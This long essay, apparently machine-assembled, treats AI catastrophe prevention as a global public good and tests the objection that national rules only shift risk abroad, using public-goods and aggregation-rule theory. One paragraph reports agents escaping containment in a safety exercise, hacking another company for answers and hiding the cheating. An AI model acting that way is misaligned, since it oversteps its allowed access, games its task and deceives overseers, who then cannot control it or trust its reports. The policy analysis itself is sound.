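# AI catastrophe prevention as a global public good, and the objection that national rules only move the danger abroad

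## Public goods, AI catastrophe and national rules

AI catastrophe prevention is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing harm that crosses borders and kills or disempowers very many people. When one country makes that harm less likely, people everywhere become safer, including those in countries that did nothing. The country that acted still bears the cost, because its companies run the tests, delay products or cancel training runs. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good. They developed the theory around examples such as lighthouses, defence and clean air, but it also applies to the current dispute over whether AI rules that one country adopts alone make anybody safer.

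### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from enjoying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the economist Paul Samuelson defined such goods by non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A grain of rice is rival because if Bob eats it, Sally can't. A streetlight is non-excludable because if Bob pays for one outside his house, he can't stop Sally next door from seeing by it. A good can have both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither, so there are four kinds of good.

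| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good (food) | Club good (a film in a cinema) |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good (fish stocks) | Public good (national defence) |

Whether a good is public does not depend on who provides it, but it can change with technology. Radio used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, and digital broadcasting has made it possible to exclude listeners.

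Public goods are closely related to externalities, which are effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. An externality can be negative, like factory smoke, or positive, like the pollination a neighbour's orchard gets from a honey producer's bees. The danger from a powerful AI model is a negative externality because the developer and its customers agree to the deal, while everyone else bears some of the risk. Removing that risk creates a positive externality, since it benefits people who paid nothing for it.

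Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and that Bob and Sally each value at 100. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays and Bob doesn't, he gains 100 instead of 25. If she doesn't pay, he loses 50 by paying alone and nothing by staying out. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station never goes on air. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

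The result depends on the numbers. If Bob had valued the station at 200, he would have paid the whole 150 himself and Sally would have listened for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member has enough at stake to supply the good regardless of what the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, out of self-interest. So a country may still have good reason to act when others free ride, depending on how much of the benefit it keeps.

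### What makes a public good global

Public goods differ in reach. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, gives fireworks as an example of a local public good, national defence as a national one and the metric system as a global one. The more serious examples of global public goods are usually a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, extends the idea across generations as well as countries. One of the definitions in Knowledge Ecology International's *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* explicitly allows the benefit to vary among consumers around the world.

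Countries can free ride just as neighbours can, but no world body can tax the United States or China the way a government can tax Bob and Sally to build the station. Chin gives the example of the Paris climate agreement, under which rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance. The money consistently fell short, the United States withdrew in 2020, and the agreement gave nobody much power to do anything about either.

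Chin also raises the problem that many public goods have costs today and benefits much later. This may be worse for AI than for most public goods, because a testing requirement costs money this year, while its benefit is preventing a disaster, which nobody can observe.

### AI catastrophe and catastrophe rules

An AI catastrophe is harm from advanced AI, by accident, misuse or loss of control, large enough to cross borders and kill or disempower very many people. Legislators have set the bar a good deal lower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts three sorts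 of incident:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

An accident that injured 51 people in Fresno could qualify, but it would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense above, and preventing it would mainly benefit Californians. So only part of what such a law prevents is a global matter.

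Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it shows that loss of control, one of the three routes to catastrophe, is more than hypothetical.

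A catastrophe rule is a binding national rule meant to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as required testing, a limit on risky training or a delay. Four examples give the range:

- SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) dates as taking effect on January 1, 2026, obliges the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and obliges frontier developers generally to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
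- New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, will impose similar duties of disclosure, risk management and incident reporting from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.
- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as the Washington think tank CSIS sets out in *Toward a Federal Framework*.
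- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI altogether and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

California and New York are states and the EU is a bloc, but they belong on the list because each binds only one jurisdiction, while a catastrophe would reach far beyond it. The two states also belong because Congress has left American states to write the binding rules on this subject.

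These rules differ widely in what they require. None of the three enacted laws forbids anyone to train a model, and they affect the chance of a catastrophe mostly indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about risk, with companies designing their own precautions and public bodies checking their claims. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The proposed federal ban faces "long odds" in Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). "National AI rules" can therefore require a company to publish a document it had largely written already, or to shut down its main line of work. The worry that rules will drive developers abroad looks far-fetched for SB 53 but might be quite serious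 for a ban.

### The good and the means of supplying it

People who call AI safety a public good often conflate the good itself, a low chance of catastrophe, with the means of supplying it. Those means include restraint (not training or releasing a dangerous model), safety research, monitoring of developers and models, and the ability to respond when something goes wrong.

A low chance of AI catastrophe passes both tests for a public good. Brazil can benefit from it without reducing Japan's benefit, and a country that halved the danger could not stop a neighbour that had contributed nothing from benefiting too. This second point is partly true by definition, since harm that stays within one country doesn't count as an AI catastrophe. The empirical question is how much of the danger from AI would cross borders. For engineered pathogens or a model that has escaped its developer's control, it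 is hard to see what would keep the harm within one country.

Nobody can opt out of a public good. Once a country has an army, its pacifists are defended along with everybody else. Similarly, a government willing to accept more danger in exchange for faster AI progress still receives whatever safety other countries produce. But unlike a pacifist, who can do little to weaken the army, a government with enough chips and engineers can raise the danger for the whole world by building the risky model itself. It therefore matters a lot how countries' efforts combine, and whether one country's carelessness can cancel another's precautions.

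The means of preventing an AI catastrophe range from private goods to nearly public ones. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research funding and specialist talent are both rival and excludable, which makes them private goods. A safety technique is close to a public good once it is published, but a company can keep it secret. Governments may want it kept secret too, because some safety work also makes models more capable. Better tools for seeing what goes on inside a model, for instance, could help both a safety inspector and a competitor. A low chance of catastrophe is still a public good, but countries may hold back what is needed to achieve it.

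The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must refrain from something harmful, such as polluting. Paying for safety research is a contribution, while pausing training is a form of restraint. The distinction matters because when one party holds back, another might do the harmful thing instead. If Britain stops its own companies from training a dangerous model, a foreign company may see an opportunity to train one, whereas British funding for a better safety test gives no other country a new reason to do so.

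Two AI executives have made their own restraint conditional on that of others. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites their statements from early 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Bob would keep his money even if he knew that Sally was paying, but Hassabis and Amodei, taken at face value, would join in. They lack assurance that others would do the same, which may be an easier problem to solve than a true prisoner's dilemma. Their statements to the press don't show whether they would keep to a pause once rivals had stopped.

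### Who has called AI safety a global public good

Policymakers widely used the phrase "global public good" long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1999, Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern published the book *Global Public Goods*, which Kaul and colleagues later described as an attempt to make the concept a common policymaking tool. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese working report, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

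The best-known statement followed that September in Venice, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for leading scientists from China and the West. Participants in the series include Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In the statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists argued that because the risks are global, it is necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They asked for an international body to coordinate emergency preparedness, for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, and for independent safety research funds that would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development.

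Other documents used the phrase differently. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed later in September 2024, applied it to AI itself and to shared scientific understanding of it. A United Nations advisory body used it in the same month for pooled scientific knowledge. In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues, 16 authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese universities and elsewhere, reviewed these usages without choosing one. They also questioned the framing itself, because if safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. The worry is fair, since calling something a public good explains why the world gets too little of it but doesn't settle who should pay for it.

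### The leakage objection

Blomquist and colleagues also mention "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with lighter rules. This is one form of regulatory leakage, in which a rule at home increases the regulated activity abroad. The leakage objection to catastrophe rules is that if one country restrains frontier development, the building of the most capable AI models of the day, the work will move to rival states or rivals will do more of it themselves. On this view, the country gives up its position for nothing, because the world ends up no safer, and perhaps less safe if the rivals are more careless.

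This objection is stronger than the complaint about free riding, though people often confuse the two. When other countries free ride, a country's rule still lowers the danger, but the burden is shared unfairly. Under full leakage, the rule only moves the danger abroad and doesn't lower it at all.

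## How separate efforts combine: sum, weakest link and best shot

How much good a country does by acting alone depends on how its effort combines with everyone else's. Small cuts in carbon emissions by ten countries add up, but ten countries that each build a tenth of a rocket to deflect an asteroid achieve nothing unless they put the parts together. Economists call the way separate contributions combine into the total amount of a public good its aggregation rule. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list it as one of four properties that affect how well the world supplies such a good. The others are non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefit spreads.

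### Three aggregation rules

Economists used to assume that the total amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that many public goods work differently and described two other rules. In the formulas below, xᵢ is country i's contribution, n is the number of countries, and X is the amount of the good that every country receives.

| Type of good | Formula | What sets the level |
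|---|---|---|
| Summation good | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | All contributions together |
| Weakest-link good | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | The smallest contribution |
| Best-shot good | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | The largest contribution |

Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8 units. Everyone then gets 15 units of a summation good, 2 of a weakest-link good or 8 of a best-shot good. If the middle country raises its contribution from 5 to 6, the sum rises to 16 but the minimum and maximum don't change, so the extra unit provides a benefit only if the good is a summation good.

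Hirshleifer explained the weakest link with a story, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, about a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, as high as he likes. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer's example of the best shot was missile defence, in which several batteries fire at one incoming nuclear missile. One hit is enough to save everybody, and a second adds no protection.

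Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with city walls. A single wall's strength might depend on the total labour put into it, or only on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

### What self-interested countries do

Suppose each country gains b from one more unit of the good, and contributing that unit costs a country c. A self-interested country compares b with c, but all n countries together gain nb.

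When efforts add up, a country pays for a unit of prevention if its own benefit, b, exceeds the cost, c. But the unit is worth having whenever the combined benefit to all n countries, nb, exceeds c. If c lies between b and nb, nobody pays for something that would leave the group better off. This problem gets worse as the group grows. Varian shows that when the members are all alike, the total they supply voluntarily stays the same however many there are, while the total they ought to supply keeps rising. When they differ, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies everything in Varian's model, even if another member could do it at lower cost.

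Under the weakest link, suppose every other country contributes 5 units. If the remaining country raises its contribution from 4 to 5, everyone's protection rises by one unit, which is worthwhile for that country if b > c. Going from 5 to 6 costs just as much and changes nothing. Each country therefore wants to match the lowest contribution among the others, up to the level it would choose for itself, and has no reason to contribute more. Free riding doesn't benefit a country either, because contributing less than everyone else reduces its own protection too.

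This leaves many stable outcomes. If everyone is at 5, nobody gains by moving alone, and the same holds at 3 or at 0. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that any common level is an equilibrium if it is no higher than what the least eager member wants. All the members prefer the highest of these levels, so their interests don't conflict the way Bob's and Sally's did, but to reach it they must each expect the others to choose it too.

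Economists disagree about which level the members would reach. Hirshleifer settled on the highest in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to the original paper. Varian explains that if members act in turn and can see what earlier ones did, the first can safely start high because the others will match it. Cornes and Hartley are more doubtful, because people in experiments haven't reliably picked the equilibrium best for everyone.

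Under the best shot, at most one country pays, since a second contribution no larger than the first is wasted. If b > c, a country gains by paying when no other country does, but each would rather another country paid. If b < c, nobody pays, even when the world as a whole would gain. Ideally the country with the lowest cost would pay, but the incentives don't guarantee this. Refusing early even has an advantage. Varian shows that when two members move in turn, the first can often contribute nothing and leave the job to the second, and the level of the good is then the same or lower.

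Hirshleifer concluded that public goods are undersupplied less under the weakest link than under the sum, and more under the best shot. He used this to explain why people are unusually selfless after disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

### An example with three countries

Suppose countries A, B and C each gain 10 from every unit of some global public good. The table shows each country's gain after costs. Under the sum rule, each country that pays buys one unit. Under the weakest-link and best-shot rules, only one unit is available.

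| Rule and cost to each payer | Only A pays | All three pay | What self-interested countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 12 | A loses 2, B and C gain 10 each | Each gains 18 | Nobody pays |
| Weakest link, 6 | A loses 6, B and C get nothing | Each gains 4 | All pay or none does |
| Best shot, 8 | A gains 2, B and C gain 10 each | Each gains 2 | One pays |
| Best shot, 12 | A loses 2, B and C gain 10 each | Each loses 2 | Nobody pays |

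When the countries' efforts add up, each unit of prevention costs the country providing it 12 and brings the three countries 30 in total, but country A gets only 10 of that. A therefore does better to provide nothing, even if the other two each provide a unit, because it then gets 20 at no cost instead of the 18 it would have left after paying for a unit of its own.

Under the weakest link, A has no such temptation. If B and C contribute, A gains 4 by contributing too and nothing by staying out. But if either of them doesn't, A loses the 6 it put in. A can expect to gain by contributing only if the chance that both others contribute is above 60%. If B and C decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than about 77% likely to contribute.

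Under the best shot at a cost of 8, A gains 2 by paying, which is better than going without the good. B and C each gain 10 without paying, so A would much rather be one of them. If all three wait for each other, no one supplies the good, and if two pay at the same time, they waste 8. At a cost of 12, no country will pay, even though the unit is worth 30 to the group.

Acting alone also has different effects under these rules. If only A contributes a unit to the summation good, it loses 2, but B and C gain 20 between them. If only A contributes to the weakest-link good, it loses 6 and nobody gains. So the complaint that going first is pointless holds for a weakest-link good but not for a summation good, where the first to act may lose but still helps the others.

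### From asteroids to nuclear tests

The economist Scott Barrett applied this theory to world politics. His *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio and slowing climate change as cases in which countries face different incentives. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, describes a spectrum from goods one country can supply to goods that need every country.

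Best-shot goods, which Barrett calls single best efforts, are at one end of the range. A system for diverting an asteroid would protect everyone, whoever built it. A country able to build one would probably gain more than it spent, but its leaders would still prefer another country to pay for it.

At the other end are weakest links, such as the eradication of a disease. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, it could return to countries that had got rid of it. According to *Rethinking malaria*, health officials saw international coordination as the way to avoid "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries continually reinfected each other. An independent committee certified the eradication of smallpox in December 1979, according to Bhattacharya (2008) in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*. Polio has been harder to eradicate. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988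 to eradicate it by 2000, but the effort was still running 31 years later, according to *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?*. This can't be blamed only on a few weak countries, since the same article criticises the programme for relying on an oral vaccine that itself causes some cases of polio.

Aggregate efforts, Barrett's name for summation goods, fall between these ends. They include protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much, so the world can limit warming without their help, though it would need their help to eradicate polio.

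The aggregation rule doesn't determine whether countries will cooperate. The ozone layer and the climate both depend on total emissions, but the Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on climate largely failed. Barrett attributes this to the treaties themselves, since Montreal threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, while Kyoto bound only 38 rich countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly adds that the chemicals that damage ozone had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. This seems right, and it fits the simple test above, since many countries will act without much persuasion if c is low enough.

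Barrett also devotes a chapter to mutual restraint, in which countries agree on what they ought not to do, such as test nuclear weapons. A country contributes by not testing, and it gives up a chance to improve its weapons. How these contributions combine depends on the harm. Radioactive fallout accumulates, so every test avoided helps, as under the sum. The taboo against testing is closer to a weakest link, because one country's test gives its rivals a reason to resume their own. But one violator doesn't necessarily end the taboo. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and none of the older nuclear powers openly resumed testing in those years. Mutual restraint is therefore more a different kind of contribution than a fourth formula, and it could follow any of the three.

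### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that most global problems fall between these formulas. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution counts most, the next smallest counts somewhat less, and so on. Pest control and protection against computer viruses work like this, because a careless neighbour does a lot of damage but your own precautions still help a bit. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most, but smaller ones still help. The Salk and Sabin polio vaccines are an example, since the world benefited from having the second-best one too.

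Hirshleifer's correction gives a formula for the cases between the sum and the weakest link. The amount everyone receives is X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and the weights fall as the contributions get larger. X is the sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. Contributions of 2, 5 and 8 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ would give everyone 6.5 units, compared with 15 under the sum and 2 under the weakest link.

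A small departure from the pure weakest-link case can bring free riding back. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units of a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each has a net gain of 4. But a country that cuts back to 1 while the other stays at 2 gains 4.5, so the arrangement doesn't last. In the stable outcome, one country contributes a single unit and gains 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3. In another of their examples, the benefits of extra effort decline more slowly, and both countries contributing 2 is stable. So whether countries free ride on a good that is roughly weakest-link also depends on how much protection remains when one of them cuts back.

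The dispute over who contributes also returns here. If two countries each tossed a coin to decide whether to contribute a unit, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither did. Arce and Sandler propose an institution that sends both countries a common signal, which works like a shared lottery and can prevent this outcome. This is a sensible solution for identical countries, but real countries would probably disagree about the lottery too.

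With a better-shot good, a country may lose little or nothing by helping. In another of the paper's examples, one country contributes 2 units and gains 3, while its partner contributes nothing and gains 7. If the partner contributes one unit, it still gains 7, because the extra benefit just covers its cost, and the first country's gain rises to 5.

### When the weakest member is poor or wants less

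Countries differ in what they can afford and in how much they care. Varian shows that, when costs vary, a larger group tends to make a summation good more reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who can supply the good cheaply. But a larger group tends to make a weakest-link good less reliable, because it is also more likely to include someone who finds the effort very expensive.

Brooks considers two islanders who want dykes of different heights. One is nervous and wants a high dyke, while the other is content with a low one. The nervous islander builds only as high as his neighbour, because any extra height would be wasted. If his neighbour builds nothing, he builds nothing either.

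Aid can solve this problem. Suppose the weakest-link good still costs each of the three countries 6, but C gains only 4 from it instead of 10. C won't pay, and A and B each miss out on a net gain of 4. If A and B each give C 1.50 on condition that it contributes, C comes out 1 ahead and they each come out 2.50 ahead. Or suppose C also gains 10 but doesn't have 6 to spend. A and B can cover C's share, at 3 each, and still come out 1 ahead. They don't need to be generous, because they are paying for their own safety. Anomaly notes that Barrett makes a similar point about failed states. Any country may be the weak link in an effort that needs everyone, so each has some reason to support the stability of all the others. *Rethinking malaria* counts strong backing from both the United States and the Soviet Union among the reasons the smallpox campaign succeeded.

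If C expects aid, it has a reason to exaggerate its poverty or its indifference. Arce and Sandler mention such misrepresentation as a difficulty when members differ. The donors can also free ride on each other, which turns the weakest-link problem between rich and poor into a summation problem among the rich. C needs just over 2 to change its mind, and it doesn't care whether the money comes from A or B, so each donor may wait for the other.

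Penalties are another way to raise the minimum. Varian considers a legal standard of care, under which anyone who falls short must compensate the others for their losses if the system fails. Each member then prefers to meet the standard when everyone else does, and everyone knows what level to expect. This works where there is a court to enforce it, but no court can reliably make a powerful country pay, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to collect.

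Brooks also makes a more basic objection that the islanders can stop depending on one another. On a square island with two owners, each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. The nervous islander can add a third length of dyke across the middle and protect his own land whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour uses this inner wall and builds along his own coast, they build five lengths between them. Cooperating would take only four, which saves money but is no longer necessary for survival.

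A supposed weakest-link good may still leave each country able to protect itself. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good, but a country can get much of the protection by vaccinating its own children, whatever its neighbours do. It can't safely stop vaccinating until the disease is gone everywhere. An AI catastrophe might cross borders freely, in which case a country may have no similar way to protect itself.

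### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They expected the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. When players moved one after another, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for each rule. When players made sealed bids, without seeing what the others were doing, Harrison and Hirshleifer found only partial progress towards the ideal.

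Results for larger groups are much less encouraging. The classic experiment is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. The players then learned the lowest effort and played again.

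Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, and it was obvious which outcome was best. The players' efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of players had reached 1.

The players' failure was not due to misunderstanding the game. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 84% of players immediately chose 7, the highest level, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84% fell to 1, the lowest level, within five rounds, even though most of the groups had just reached 7 together.

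Pairs did far better under the same payoffs. When the same two people played together every round, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. When players got a new partner each round, their choices showed no clear trend. So a small group seems to help most when its members keep dealing with each other, because they can then show each other that high effort is safe.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect of group size. Suppose players choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, while choosing 7 brings $1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents if anyone doesn't. Choosing 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, each must be more than 95% likely, so a player who thinks well of all the others can still be right to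 choose 1. If all 193 members of the United Nations played this game, each would need to believe that every other member was more than 99.6% likely to choose 7.

Crawford adds that the good outcome is fragile in a large group even after the players reach it. If one player slips to low effort, low effort becomes the better choice for everyone else, and once others follow, the group can't recover. Van Huyck and his coauthors ran a related game in which earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one careless player couldn't ruin the result for everyone. Groups in that game settled near whatever level they started at. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, caution that the two games also differed in how heavily they penalised players for misjudging the others, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using the median.

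Devetag and Ortmann's survey is more optimistic overall, concluding that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Several teams repeated the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but other experimenters found that people coordinate better when the best outcome pays more, when effort costs less and when there are more rounds. Communication also helps a lot. In one two-player game, both players got 1,000 points if both took a risk, a player who took the risk alone got nothing, and a player who played safe always got 800. Without communication, players often failed to reach the best outcome. They still failed fairly often when only one of them could send a message, but the failures disappeared when both could.

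That conclusion looks too hopeful for a large group of strangers who can't talk and where one defector ruins the result for everyone. It is more plausible for a few governments that negotiate for years. But the undergraduates in the experiments learned the true minimum after every round, while governments would first need a way to check what the others had done.

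## Which rule fits AI catastrophe prevention

No single aggregation rule fits AI catastrophe prevention, because contributions to restraint, safety research, monitoring and emergency response combine in different ways. The primer in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about AI in general, separating problems that depend on one actor from those that depend on some combination of actors.

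### Sorting the parts of prevention

Restraint is close to a weakest-link good, because one careless developer can harm everyone, however careful the others are. In Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, Ben Harack suggests that AI may pose the same kind of problem as biological weapons research, where a single country that refuses to stop endangers all the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a worldwide halt to dangerous AI advances, which would be an attempt to raise the minimum level of restraint everywhere at once.

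Alignment methods make AI systems act as their developers intend, and evaluation methods test whether a system has dangerous abilities or aims. Both are close to best-shot goods. If a laboratory in Toronto finds a reliable way to catch a model deceiving its users, a laboratory in Beijing can use it without rediscovering it. One good method can also reduce several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the same model might help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can work against all of them.

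The protection from monitoring, defence and incident response is closer to the sum of what each country contributes. Suppose three countries each have a 40% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time. If they watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 78%. If one stops watching, it falls to 64%. Each additional country raises the chance, but by less than the one before. Vaccine stockpiles, repairs to insecure software and teams that can shut down a runaway model add up in a similar way.

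| Part of prevention | Closest rule | What one country's effort does |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in dangerous development | Weakest link | Removes one source of danger and leaves the others |
| Alignment and evaluation methods | Best shot | Can serve every developer that adopts the method |
| Monitoring, defence and incident response | Sum | Adds to what other countries do |

Blomquist and colleagues sort the parts a little differently. Their example of a sum is jointly developing standards for assessing safety, which they compare to the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals. Their examples of a best shot are breakthroughs in robustness or in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified). They put both monitoring and basic safety capabilities under the weakest link, and want them in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. They compare this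 to disease surveillance.

The rule that fits monitoring depends on who can see what. Several countries can watch the same construction site by satellite, so their efforts add up. But if only the host government can enter a laboratory, nobody else can make up for its failure to look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that countries will sign safety agreements and carry on in classified programmes. Monitoring would then be weakest in those programmes, where it is most needed.

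### Does one country's caution help?

Under a pure weakest-link rule, caution is useless unless it comes from the least careful developer. That is too strong for most of the danger from AI. Suppose developer i has a chance pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the risks are independent, so one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world avoids catastrophe only if every developer does, so the total danger is:

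P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

If two countries have one developer each, and each developer has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the probability that both avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the total risk is 9.75%. Under the pure minimum rule, it is 5%.

| | Danger with independent risks | Danger under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries at 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
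| A halves its risk | 7.4% | 5% |
| A removes its risk | 5% | 5% |
| Both halve their risk | 4.9% | 2.5% |

With independent risks, A nearly halves the world's danger by stopping, even if B changes nothing.

The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks they considered, assuming business as usual. But they counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a much lower threshold than the one that matters here.

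The higher B's risk, the less A's caution is worth. When A cuts its own risk by one percentage point, the total risk falls by 1 − p_B points. That is 0.95 points if B's risk is 5%, 0.5 points if it is 50%, and 0.05 points if it is 95%. So B's risk makes unilateral restraint by A nearly pointless only if B is almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The least careful developer does matter more, though. If A's risk is 5% and B's is 10%, the total danger is 14.5%. A can bring it down to 10% by stopping, while B can bring it down to 5%. Restraint therefore behaves like a sum that leans towards the weakest link. (The logarithms of the countries' chances of avoiding catastrophe add up exactly.)

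Restraint is more valuable when the risk recurs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, stress that an AI catastrophe could happen at many stages of development, including long after the first very powerful systems. If A and B each ran a 5% risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 64%. If A stopped at the start, the chance would be 40%.

All this depends heavily on the two countries' risks being independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different safety techniques may share failure modes, so several layers of protection could fail for the same reason. Developers who rely on the same techniques could also fail together. If A and B would cause a catastrophe in exactly the same circumstances, the total danger is 5% and stays at 5% when A stops, as under the minimum rule. The truth is probably between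 full independence and complete overlap. If a shared flaw accounted for about three percentage points of each country's risk and separate mistakes for the other two, the total danger would be about 6.8%, and A could lower it to about 5% by stopping.

The formula also holds B's risk fixed when A changes course, which the leakage objection disputes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every field. In the model, a catastrophe hurts the winner and the losers equally, so it cancels out of each player's choice between waiting and deploying. The players therefore race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. But it cancels out only if it is just as likely when a player waits as when the player deploys. In the example above, A reduces the danger by 4.75 points by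 staying out, so a government that cared about its own survival would have a reason to wait.

### The unilateralist's curse

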